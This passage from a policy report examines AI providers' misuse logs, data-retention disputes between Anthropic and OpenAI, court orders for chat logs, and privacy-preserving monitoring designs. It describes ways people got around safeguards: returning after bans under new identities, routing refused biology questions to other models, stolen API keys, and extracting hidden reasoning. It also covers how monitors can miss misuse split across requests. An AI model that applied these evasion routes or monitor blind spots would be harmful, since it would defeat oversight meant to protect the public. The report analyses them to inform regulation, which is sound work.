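The duration column matters most to a regulator, and it has the fewest entries. A law could require providers to detect serious misuse within a set time, but checking compliance would mean knowing both when the misuse began and when the provider noticed it.

Outside information exposed some campaigns that the logs alone might not have, and an inspector with only the log would lack such leads. In the Central African case, the tip came from INPACT and its All Eyes on Wagner project, which had been investigating the radio station. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how OpenAI uncovered a fake expert community promoting Russian interests after looking into AI-generated posts on social media. That case involved ChatGPT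 accounts, but the same approach works for API traffic.

In the dating-app case, even a perfect monitor reading a complete log might not have detected the fraud. A Chinese studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people, who exchanged messages with at least 25,000 real ones. Claude generated about 2.36 million messages over two weeks. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary roleplay or companion app, but the studio advertised everyone on the service as human. Someone had to look at the apps to recognise the fraud. Anthropic says that neither the deception nor the way the studio made money was visible in any single exchange.

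### Stolen keys and identity checks

An API key works for anyone who has it. The hacker who attacked European political parties ran the whole month-long campaign on keys stolen from Anthropic's customers and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. In another case, criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks. Anthropic emphasises that the thieves took the keys from customers' systems, not its own.

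The log lists this activity under the name of the key's rightful owner. An inspector who saw a software company's account suddenly start probing a retailer's website might suspect the software company. The company would also pass any identity check, because it is a real business with a real payment card.

Identity checks do more against mass registration of fake accounts. Anthropic can require users to prove who they are when its systems detect signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from a country where it does not sell Claude, and it bans accounts that fail. It had already tightened verification in February for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters used most. A copier that needs thousands of accounts also needs thousands of identities that will pass the checks, which costs money and leaves more traces.

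Determined criminals can still pass identity checks. One Russian-speaking group in the September report opened accounts in bulk on financial exchanges and online marketplaces, using automation to help pass the sites' identity checks. A reseller that passes a check has identified itself but not its customers. Anthropic found one reseller's account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who sent tens of thousands of messages within days. One customer used Claude to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed it because the work was explicitly about weakening a virus.

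In biology, the meaning of a request can also depend on who sends it, because the same experiment, requested in the same words, may serve vaccine research in one laboratory and a weapons programme in another. Anthropic concludes that providers should offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to users whose institutions they have checked, and should retain data to detect misuse. The recommendation to retain data supports Anthropic's own disputed retention rule for its most capable models, but the cases provide some evidence for it, because ZDR hid part of what Anthropic was trying to investigate.

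### A banned operator who came back

In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked every exchange connected with a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Despite the block, Anthropic investigated the request, partly because the work was planned for a military research institute.

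Anthropic found that requests like this one normally went through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where it does not offer Claude. The platform routed their traffic through the United States and used a service with zero data retention (ZDR), which hid the content from Anthropic. The platform's developers also used Claude accounts without ZDR to help build it, and much of what Anthropic learned seems to have come from those accounts.

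Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks and informed other AI companies and government authorities. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks it was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform, while the scientists still reached Claude through partners with zero data retention. It also changed the platform so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to other companies' more permissive models. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit the written results. In September Anthropic was still banning accounts connected with the group.

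Detection and investigation had both worked, but the ban failed because new accounts were easy to get and other models were available. Similarly, when Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using for copying, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Providers can try to stop people from registering again, as OpenAI did after it banned accounts connected with scams in the Cambodian city of Poipet, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

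Providers can also make misuse less rewarding. OpenAI reported in *Combatting adversarial distillation* that its own automated attackers recovered hidden reasoning from an earlier request 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but only 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. This internal test does not show how much real copiers still obtain, since they can change their methods too.

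### When to tell the police

A provider that finds a dangerous user has to decide whether to tell anyone. Anthropic says it shares information with the authorities "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to Anthropic.

The shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026 made it a public question whether AI providers should tell the police about threats they find. OpenAI had reportedly banned the attacker's account months earlier without doing so. The account was for consumer chat, not the API, but a provider that finds a threat in an API log faces a similar choice. A ban stops the person from using one company's model, but it does not reduce the danger to other people, and the provider can no longer see what the person does next.

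The obvious argument for a legal duty to report is that the provider may have the only warning. The main argument against it is the number of false alarms. Because serious misuse is rare, most flags can be wrong even when the monitor is accurate. If providers had to pass every flag to the police, the police would struggle to find the few that mattered.

A narrower duty could apply only once an employee has read the conversation and found a specific, serious threat. An inspector could check compliance afterwards if the company recorded when the conversation was flagged, who reviewed it and why they did or did not refer it. Such a rule might discourage companies from looking closely, since the duty would not arise until an employee read the conversation. The rule would therefore have to address how much the company must review.

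With API use, the police would usually have to get the user's name from the provider's business customer. If they asked after the normal retention period, the conversation itself might be gone.

### What a seller's own report can establish

The threat reports show that serious misuse of frontier models happens and that logs can help uncover it, but not how common it is. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it has found. In these reports, OpenAI and Anthropic don't estimate how much misuse they missed or say how many customers they wrongly flagged.

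Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable potential for misuse. Anthropic already considered these institutions worrying, so the share of harmless work among all customers is presumably much higher.

Reports that a provider found nothing are hard to interpret. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Claude Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. The safeguards may have kept attackers away, or the monitors may have missed them, and outsiders cannot tell which from the report.

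Large enforcement totals are nearly as ambiguous. OpenAI's action against unauthorised copying affected thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week in 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. There may be many copiers, or a few who keep opening new accounts, and some of the banned customers may have done nothing wrong.

The companies have reasons to present their findings in a particular way. Anthropic used its February report on copying to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it had long supported. The findings may still be true, but this is a reason to check them. The failures disclosed in the reports deserve more trust than the successes, because a company gains little by inventing failures. Anthropic disclosed that its safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the Yemeni weapons developers' requests,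 and that two researchers' work on toxins and venoms went largely unimpeded. It eventually banned both researchers for using Claude from unsupported regions rather than for their biology work.

Some cases leave public evidence. CNA reported that OpenAI identified nearly 100 articles that an Iranian operation placed with real media outlets under invented names between July 2025 and October 2026, and anyone can look for such articles. Providers usually don't name the victims of espionage, and they never name the accounts used to copy models. An inspector with access to the records could add a good deal in these cases, as outside reviewers did with OpenAI's records of an incident in July 2026. The inspector could ask for a random sample of flags instead of the provider's chosen examples, and for the closed investigations that found nothing.

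### Use that leaves no record with the provider

Even a provider that kept complete logs would see only part of many operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use different AI models at different stages of their work. The dating-app studio used other companies' models to suggest replies and generate pictures. A Chinese researcher used Claude to build software for attacking air defences and connected it to a model on his institution's internal network. No provider would have a log of that model's use.

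Resellers can hide who is using a model, and sometimes which model they are using. Anthropic found that Moonshot had silently forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, while the customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi. One of them, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing camera footage to track an individual. Anthropic would have logged this customer's requests as traffic from one of several thousand fraudulent accounts, most of them apparently in Singapore or Japan. In another case, a criminal group sold discounted access to Claude but secretly passed its customers' requests to another model, so those requests left no trace in Anthropic's log.

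Threat reports contain almost nothing about misuse of privately run open-weight models, because no provider logs it. The reports therefore over-represent people who want the best closed models enough to risk being watched. This matters more in fields where open-weight models are closer behind closed ones. If they trail by only months, inspectors can use logs to monitor a new dangerous capability for only those months, after which cautious users can move to private hardware.

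Unauthorised copying may shorten that period. Several of the companies that Anthropic accuses of it publish the parameters of their leading models. Anthropic says that distillation can transfer dangerous capabilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about biology or hacking, and that the original model's safeguards do not transfer with them. It bases this on its own research and has an obvious interest in the conclusion. Theft of a model's parameters would be worse, because the thief would have the original model rather than an imitation. The thefts in Anthropic's report are of API keys, and the use of a stolen key still appears in a log, though under the wrong name.

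People also use weaker models when stronger ones block their work. In May 2026 Anthropic discovered a researcher who had spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so the researcher used two models from its weakest class, mainly for data analysis and help with study design. Anthropic judged the benefit limited. An open-weight model of similar ability could have given the same help without leaving a log for Anthropic to find.

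## What logging costs in privacy and business

Most of what a provider logs is ordinary work by people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic wanted more of it stored to help detect misuse. Its business customers had reasons to object, and in 2026 their objections led the company to change its terms within three months.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and a more restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, and its 30-day retention rule took effect the same day. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. The rule affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), whether they bought directly from Anthropic or through a cloud company. Forrester (2026) told its clients in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* that the rule overrode any zero-retention agreement they had negotiated and that they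 could not opt out. To keep ZDR, they had to stay with other Claude models.

Besides looking for attacks spread over many requests, Anthropic wanted to use the stored traffic to find new methods of bypassing its safeguards and to reduce false alarms, which would also benefit honest customers, according to Forrester. Anthropic said that none of its staff could read the conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers could open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag. It promised to delete everything after 30 days except flagged content and anything the law required it to keep. It could keep flagged content for up to two years, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Reportedly Restricts Claude Fable 5 Use Over Anthropic Data Retention Policy*. Anthropic might therefore keep a customer's harmless work about 24 times as long if it set off a false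 alarm.

Microsoft was the most prominent company reported to have restricted Fable 5. It limited employees' use of the model while its lawyers studied the retention rule, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*, which cites Reuters and The Verge. It blocked Fable 5 in the model menu of the version of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, that its staff use. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft tells employees to avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* reported that other Claude models stayed on the menu because they ran under ZDR. Microsoft was worried that employees might accidentally share confidential information, even though its cloud service, Foundry, sells Fable 5 to other companies. These reports seem to go back to a single article, and they describe a temporary review rather than a final refusal.

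Some customers also distrusted Anthropic's motives. In an online discussion, *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic for Mythos*, one commenter argued that AI providers have a strong incentive to use customers' data to compete with those customers, and could do so in secret. Anthropic says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission. Customers cannot check this directly, but they would not need to take a provider's word for it if the provider never held their data.

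### OpenAI's offer and Anthropic's change of course

In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would endanger its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". It still considered the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. About a week later, on 19 August, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering ZDR for its frontier models and previewed Private Safety Processing, an automated system that looks for patterns across a customer's requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them.

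OpenAI did not dispute that monitors need to see more than one request. Its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. The two providers differed over who should hold the conversations and who could read them. OpenAI was still testing its system with early customers, while Anthropic's rule was already in force.

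The timing suited OpenAI commercially. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) described the move as a way to compete with Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public while competing with Anthropic for business customers.

Anthropic changed course on 1 September. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that would let customers keep stored conversations in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys, while Anthropic's software scanned them. Any flags would go to the customer, with no review by Anthropic's employees. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use the Fable models with zero data retention (ZDR).

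Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. According to Anthropic, customers generally understood the security value of retention, but many in regulated industries found it difficult to use models that required it. Some of their staff handle privileged legal documents, non-public financial information or drug-safety reports, and rules tightly restrict who may see them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) cautions that those consulted were a self-selected group of large buyers, not a survey of the market. It concludes that they objected only to Anthropic's staff doing the review, never to review itself.

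Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, went further and wrote that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. That claim is too sweeping, because the GDPR covers personal data and lets companies store it if they have a valid legal basis and meet the law's other conditions. Still, establishing all of this with a new supplier is considerable work for a bank or hospital.

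### Where the dispute stood in late November

The headline on Willing's article was premature. Metz reported in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that an early version of the new system, released on 23 November, still required business customers to retain prompts and outputs from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models for 30 days, but let them do so on their own cloud services. Retention by Anthropic or the cloud company remains the default. Anthropic had extended the retention rule to two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

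The temporary ZDR option covers only eligible customers' own internal business applications, although some products built on Claude may extend it to their business customers on terms agreed with Anthropic. Anthropic can withdraw the option, including in response to misuse. For customers who move to the new system, Anthropic still requires conversations to be stored, but it no longer holds them and its staff cannot read them.

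OpenAI has since gone further in the same direction. It began introducing Private Safety Processing in September, but only a small group of companies could use it by late November, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a Russian news report. On 25 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was testing Private Inference, which is meant to hide customers' requests from OpenAI even while its models process them.

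These arrangements would be less convenient for an inspector than the June rule. Anthropic could show that its software had raised an alert, but the inspector would have to ask the customer, who might be the suspect, for the conversation that triggered it.

### How much the rule cost Anthropic

It is unclear from Anthropic's sales figures whether data retention has hurt its business. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter, which was slow growth for Anthropic. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi lists Fable's data-retention problem among the causes and says that Anthropic discusses it in its prospectus. But he also mentions that people disliked several of Anthropic's other models, that OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and that demand may dip in the summer.

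Government action also makes the figures harder to interpret. In June the US Department of Commerce imposed export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers until the restrictions were lifted, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). A company that stopped using Fable 5 that month may have had no choice. The effect of privacy can't be isolated from the September announcement either, because Anthropic paired it with a new model, a 75% price cut for reusing text the model had already processed, and safeguards that interrupted users less often, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported.

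Anthropic's own conduct is better evidence. In August it called retention essential for its most capable models, but less than three weeks after OpenAI's announcement it offered some customers those models without any retention, presumably because it expected the rule to cost it business. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* also links Anthropic's policy change to OpenAI's offer.

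This is a problem for any scheme that relies on providers to keep logs voluntarily. A provider that keeps more logs than its rivals loses customers to them, even if all of them agree that retention would make their models safer. A law that applied to every provider would remove that disadvantage, though customers could still move to open-weight models on their own computers. But competition did not eliminate monitoring. Both companies responded by building systems that still look across many requests, and they might not have done so as quickly if customers had accepted the June rule.

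### The case for keeping records

The main argument for retention is still that some attacks become visible only when several sessions are viewed together. In one operation that Anthropic reported in September, an AI agent targeting about 50 organisations delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). A monitor that discarded each exchange after scoring it could not have connected those sessions from their content.

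Retaining logs also protects the customers who object to it. Comparing new requests with an account's past traffic may reveal that someone has stolen its API key, or that the customer's own AI agent has exceeded its instructions, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. Many companies already monitor their employees for this kind of behaviour.

Anthropic was willing to risk losing customers, which suggests that it believed this argument. However, nobody has published how much misuse the retained logs helped catch, and Anthropic reported no malicious cyber activity on the models that the rule covers. The chikungunya case shows that a lack of records can obstruct an investigation, but one case cannot show how often that happens.

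Anthropic also hasn't explained why it chose 30 days. Help Net Security observed that the company argued for storing data for "a meaningful period of time" without claiming that 30 days was required. Anthropic could use its existing records to test whether a monitor limited to the previous day, week or fortnight would also have caught each campaign it detected. If a week were enough for nearly all of them, the other 23 days would greatly increase customers' exposure for little added security. If detecting many of them required the full month, customers would have a better reason to accept the rule, and regulators would have a reason to consider a longer period.

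### Courts as readers of the logs

Once a company stores conversations, others may want them for reasons unrelated to AI misuse. For example, The New York Times and other news organisations sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, alleging that it trained ChatGPT on their articles and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces them. To prove this, they wanted to see what ChatGPT had told its users.

In June 2025 Judge Sidney Stein ruled that OpenAI had to continue preserving its chat logs, despite the company's objection that this raised privacy concerns for its users, Law360 reported. An order like this overrides a provider's normal deletion schedule. Anthropic's and OpenAI's retention terms both allow for this, so a customer who agrees to 30-day retention may have its data kept longer if a court orders it.

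The next dispute was over who could read the logs. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs in a copyright suit 20 million de-identified conversations, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). OpenAI objected that it knew of no court that had ordered "wholesale production of personal information at this scale" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, 2025). It proposed to search the sample itself and produce only the conversations involving the plaintiffs' work.

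Wang rejected the proposal, and on 5 January 2026 Stein upheld her rulings as "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Wang had reasoned that the 20 million logs were a small sample of the tens of billions of records OpenAI stored, and could help to assess the alleged copying, the damages and OpenAI's fair use defence. Analytics Insight's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Hand Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* lists the removal of identifying information and strict confidentiality rules among the protections she relied on. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

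These orders did not give the newspapers access to API logs. The 20 million conversations came from a random sample of ChatGPT use between December 2022 and November 2024, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) noted that the demand did not affect API customers or the business and education versions of ChatGPT. Still, a plaintiff whose case depended on API use could make much the same argument about relevance. De-identification might protect a business less than a private person. For example, removing the account name from a draft merger agreement does little to protect the companies if the text names them both.

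The argument over OpenAI's search proposal would probably recur in an AI inspection. If the provider chooses which records to produce, the other side has to trust its search. A random sample avoids this and also lets an inspector estimate how common something is, such as misuse that a monitor misses. But most conversations in the sample have nothing to do with the inspector's question, and the people who wrote them have given no cause for suspicion.

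### When police ask for prompts

Even if a provider doesn't volunteer what it knows about dangerous users, police can demand its records with a warrant or whatever order local law requires, and the provider then has little choice but to comply. Prompts can be useful evidence because people sometimes describe their plans to a model in more detail than they would to another person. They can also mislead, since novelists and security researchers ask about crimes too.

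The retention arrangement determines what police can obtain. Under ZDR, a provider could still hand over account, billing and usage records, but it would usually have no past conversations. Under the June rule, it would have up to a month of them, plus older ones that its monitors had flagged, rightly or wrongly. If the customer holds the records and the keys, police would generally have to go to the customer. The customer could then contest an excessive demand, but a dishonest customer would also be warned of the investigation.

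Willing advises companies to find out which jurisdictions can access the infrastructure that holds their data, because a promise to delete prompts does not cover the other records the service generates. A European company might be much more comfortable with its own courts' rules on searches than with those of the country where its AI provider is based.

A law on AI inspections would need to say whether inspectors may pass what they read to the police. If an inspector who comes to check a misuse monitor can also report suspected tax evasion, customers will reasonably regard the inspection as a search of their files. A rule that allowed referrals only for specific, serious threats to life would be easier to accept, but inspectors would sometimes have to stay silent about lesser crimes.

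### What a company's log gives away

Confidentiality also matters to businesses for commercial reasons, and AI agents have made the problem larger. A chatbot user chooses what to paste in, but an agent with access to a company's files, messages and databases may send much of what it finds to the model without any employee deciding to share it. The table gives typical examples.

| Secret | How it can get into an API log | Who could profit from it | Would ZDR keep it out? |
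|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | A coding agent sends files to the model | Competitors; hackers looking for flaws | Mostly |
| Deal terms | A bank or law firm asks for a summary of a draft contract | The other side; traders in the companies' shares | Mostly |
| Research plans | A drug company asks for help designing experiments | Rival laboratories | Mostly |
| Customer lists | A support agent looks up account records | Competitors; fraudsters | Mostly |
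| Usage volumes | The provider counts tokens for billing | Competitors; investors | No |

The last row is easy to overlook because it needs no conversation text. A sudden rise in a company's use of a model may mean the company is about to launch a product, and a fall may mean it is switching suppliers. Anthropic used this kind of evidence when it investigated MiniMax, and anyone who obtained an honest customer's metadata could use it in the same way.

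Logs also contain the provider's own secrets. Usage records show who its customers are and how much each buys, which competitors would want to know. Classifier scores show which kinds of misuse the monitors tend to miss, which an attacker could exploit. A provider therefore has legitimate reasons to limit what an inspector takes away, but a provider with something to hide could give the same reasons.

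For all these secrets, the harm depends on who gets the log and what they do with it. A bank that already lets government examiners see its loan files may not object in principle to an AI inspector, but it would want to know that the inspector was bound by similar rules, would not join a rival the following year, and could keep the material safe from hackers. Each extra copy of a log gives hackers another target. An inspectorate that collected logs from every major provider would hold a more valuable collection than any single provider, which is a good reason for it to examine records where they are already stored.

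### Who pays to comply

Storing text costs very little compared with generating it. A company that sends Fable 5 a billion tokens a day would pay $10,000 a day at the list price of $10 per million input tokens. A billion tokens is roughly 4 gigabytes of text, so a 30-day log would take up about 120 gigabytes. Storing that log would cost about $3 a month at an illustrative cloud price of 2.3 cents per gigabyte a month. Fees for reading and moving the data are extra and depend on how often the monitor scans it. Anthropic does not charge for its new system, but customers who choose to hold the data pay their cloud company for storage, reading and moving. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most capable models, told Metz that he expects the storage fees to be "immaterial" next to customers' other cloud bills, and this estimate supports his view.

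Staff time costs more. Under the June rule, Anthropic's reviewers had to handle the flags, but under the new system the customer's security team does. Suppose a bank runs a million sessions a month and the monitor flags 0.05% of them, the share of queries that Anthropic's classifiers flagged on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The bank would receive 500 alerts a month, which would take about 42 hours to review at five minutes each. A large bank already employs people for such work. A company with ten employees probably doesn't, and Anthropic is less likely to have consulted companies of that size.

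Legal work is another expense, and it begins before anyone sends a prompt. When a company lets a new supplier hold its data, it may have to notify its own customers, change its contracts with them and check that the supplier meets its security rules. Companies that hold the data themselves avoid much of this work. A hospital that buys nothing from Anthropic might still have to do it, because any of its software suppliers can switch a product to one of the restricted models before the hospital has assessed the change. Forrester recommended that companies treat suppliers that use Fable 5 as more critical and write explicit AI and data terms into their contracts.

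A monitor's mistakes can also harm customers. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI receives only a limited signal about the type of activity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal and may choose to share the relevant conversations. The Indian Express pointed out that OpenAI had given few details on how it would handle false positives. A wrongly flagged law firm might be unable to clear itself without showing OpenAI the privileged documents it chose ZDR to protect.

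## Designs that scan logs without exposing them

Under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, software can read a law firm's conversations but OpenAI's staff cannot. Anthropic built a similar division into its system after customers objected to its retention rule. These designs keep customers' secrets from the provider's employees, but they also often prevent those employees from checking whether the software flagged a conversation correctly.

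### Clio's summaries

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes an earlier Anthropic system for studying conversations without having staff read them. A Claude model summarised each conversation and left out private details. The system then grouped similar conversations, and Claude wrote a title and description for each group. Clio discarded groups with too few users and checked for descriptions that might still identify someone. Staff browsed the groups that remained.

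In a test on synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. On real traffic, it exposed a network of automated accounts that were using similar prompts to write search-engine spam, although none of their conversations looked like a violation on its own.

The minimum group size protects privacy, but it also hides rare misuse. If one person in a million asks for help with a pathogen, the request is merged into a larger group or left out. For safety investigations, Anthropic let a small number of authorised staff trace results back to accounts, which weakened that privacy. Clio also required Anthropic to store the conversations, so it could not be used for customers with ZDR.

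An inspector might still use such summaries to check a provider's declaration of what people use its models for, but would first have to establish that the analysis covered all of the provider's traffic.

### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's system looks for misuse by a particular customer rather than general patterns of use. For a bank with ZDR, it works roughly as follows, according to OpenAI's August preview and its documentation:

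1. The bank sets up storage that it controls, which OpenAI requires for this arrangement.
2. Employees send requests to the model. OpenAI's existing monitors judge each request individually, as they did before.
3. The prompts and responses stay in the bank's storage. OpenAI's automated review reads related interactions there together and looks for patterns.
4. If the review finds one, the bank receives a full alert. OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity.
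5. The bank can investigate using its own records, and can send OpenAI the relevant content if it appeals against action on its account.

The review therefore covers the actual text, not a summary of it. The preview doesn't define which interactions count as "related", which matters for detecting misuse split across several requests. If the review compares only requests from the same employee, two employees working together might escape it.

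The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted in August that the technical details were not yet public. OpenAI's documentation now refers customers to a technical white paper and a setup guide. A customer or inspector would still need a way to confirm that the running system works as the white paper describes.

### When OpenAI keeps the conversations

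OpenAI can remove a customer's option of holding its own records by moving the customer to Private Retention or Safety Retention for particular models.

Under Private Retention, which OpenAI used to call "Eyes Off", only software reviews the encrypted logs unless the law requires otherwise. For at least some API services, the documentation says that OpenAI may retain flagged content and a sample of requests, so an inspector trying to reconstruct a month of activity might find only part of it.

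It is also unclear how the legal exception works. OpenAI said in August that customers would control the keys to content it stored for them and that its staff would have no copy of the keys. If so, OpenAI could not comply with an order to read the logs without the customer's help. The exception may mainly concern the suspected images of child sexual abuse that OpenAI keeps for manual review.

OpenAI needs a more serious reason to impose Safety Retention, which must be reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". An OpenAI employee can then check a flag against the conversation without relying on the customer. But the customer gets written notice first, so a guilty customer could stop the activity before retention begins.

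### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) also leave the records with the customer. Help Net Security reported that eight members of a group of bank security chiefs helped define the requirements, including who would hold the keys and when a person could look at the records.

If the bank uses Claude through EFS, the system writes encrypted safety records to the bank's cloud account, where the bank controls the keys, the access policies and the audit logs. The records can include prompts, responses and the model's reasoning, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's software, run by the cloud company, occasionally scans the stored data for 15 minutes at a time, Anthropic's head of safeguards told Metz. The software looks for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities,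 and for signs that someone has stolen the bank's credentials.

When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case". According to Abdullahi in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, this contains the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. The bank's security team can load these cases into the software it already uses for other security alerts. The team reviews the transcripts and reports to Anthropic. Anthropic gets an alert and monitoring metadata but cannot open the conversations.

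The bank's own staff can't read the safety records directly either, because EFS stores them in a protected format. Presumably the security team uses the identifiers to find the conversations in the bank's other logs, or opens the records with a tool that Anthropic supplies. EFS may protect the records because they can contain the model's hidden reasoning, which people try to extract to copy the model.

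On Anthropic's own platform, EFS applies to requests sent through the Messages API, the usual route for text, from an environment set up for EFS. According to Exame, it does not automatically extend to separately uploaded files, batch job results or sessions of Claude Managed Agents, which Anthropic hosts. An inspector would have to look for those records elsewhere. Customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review are separate options, so two EFS customers may have different arrangements.

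| Arrangement | Who stores the conversations | Who can check a flag against the text | What the provider's staff normally see |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Customer | Customer | Category and severity of the alert |
| Private Retention | OpenAI, encrypted | Customer, from its own records | Category and severity of the alert |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI, if flagged | OpenAI and the customer | The flagged conversations |
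| EFS with all three options | Customer | Customer | An alert and monitoring metadata |

### Confidential computing and remote attestation

Encryption protects a stored conversation, but ordinary software has to decrypt the text to process it, and whoever runs the computer can usually read it then too. Confidential computing addresses this with a chip that isolates part of the computer's memory, so that even the machine's administrator can't read the data there.

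The customer also needs to know which program is running in the isolated memory, and can check this through remote attestation. The chip computes a hash of the program, a short string that changes if anyone alters the code, and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The customer's computer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of an approved version. It releases the key that decrypts the conversations only if the hashes match, so a different program swapped in by the provider would not receive the key.

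OpenAI's Private Inference relies on this technology. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that prompts and responses stay encrypted while the isolated hardware processes them. *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* notes that Apple takes a similar approach to Siri requests in the cloud. With Private Inference, any monitor that reads the text must also run inside the protected environment.

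Attestation shows which program is running but not whether the program is trustworthy. Someone has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the approved hash. Attestation also depends on the chip, and researchers have broken the protections of several such chips, in some cases by physically tampering with the machine, which the provider or its cloud company is well placed to do.

Updating the misuse monitor is probably the hardest practical problem. A provider changes its monitor as attackers find ways around it, and every change produces a new hash. If the provider can approve its own updates, customers have to trust the provider again. If every customer has to inspect each update, improvements arrive slowly and a dishonest customer can study the monitor. An independent inspector could approve updates for everyone, which might be more useful than reading logs.

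In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved challenges, along with appeals, incidents and whom the system must trust. This admission is helpful because Tetali leads OpenAI's work on privacy infrastructure and has an interest in the technology succeeding.

### Software that still reads everything

In all these designs, software that the provider wrote reads the customer's conversations, because it cannot recognise a plan to steal passwords without reading the plan. The privacy claim is only that the provider's employees do not read the text and that the software returns a limited result.

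The limit on the result offers real protection. If an alert can have one of 20 categories and one of five severity levels, there are 100 possible alerts. Each alert then carries less than seven bits of information, which is less than it usually takes to store one letter of text, so the software could not send a draft contract to OpenAI through a single alert.

Even a few bits can be valuable. A provider could secretly train its classifier to detect whether a customer was planning to buy a particular company, and the yes-or-no answer would be worth a lot of money. There is no evidence that either provider has done anything like this, but a customer who worries about it needs to know what the software looks for as well as how much it can send back.

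A customer who holds the encryption keys can stop the scanning by withholding them, but the software has access to the text while scanning continues. Attestation would let the customer confirm that the provider had not changed the program since someone last examined it. Anthropic's September announcement emphasises storage, keys and access policies and does not mention attestation.

In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia argues that OpenAI's design is entirely feasible and that the hard part is verifying it. This seems right. Security teams have long worked from alerts without reading everything behind them, but they usually know more about how their tools produce the alerts.

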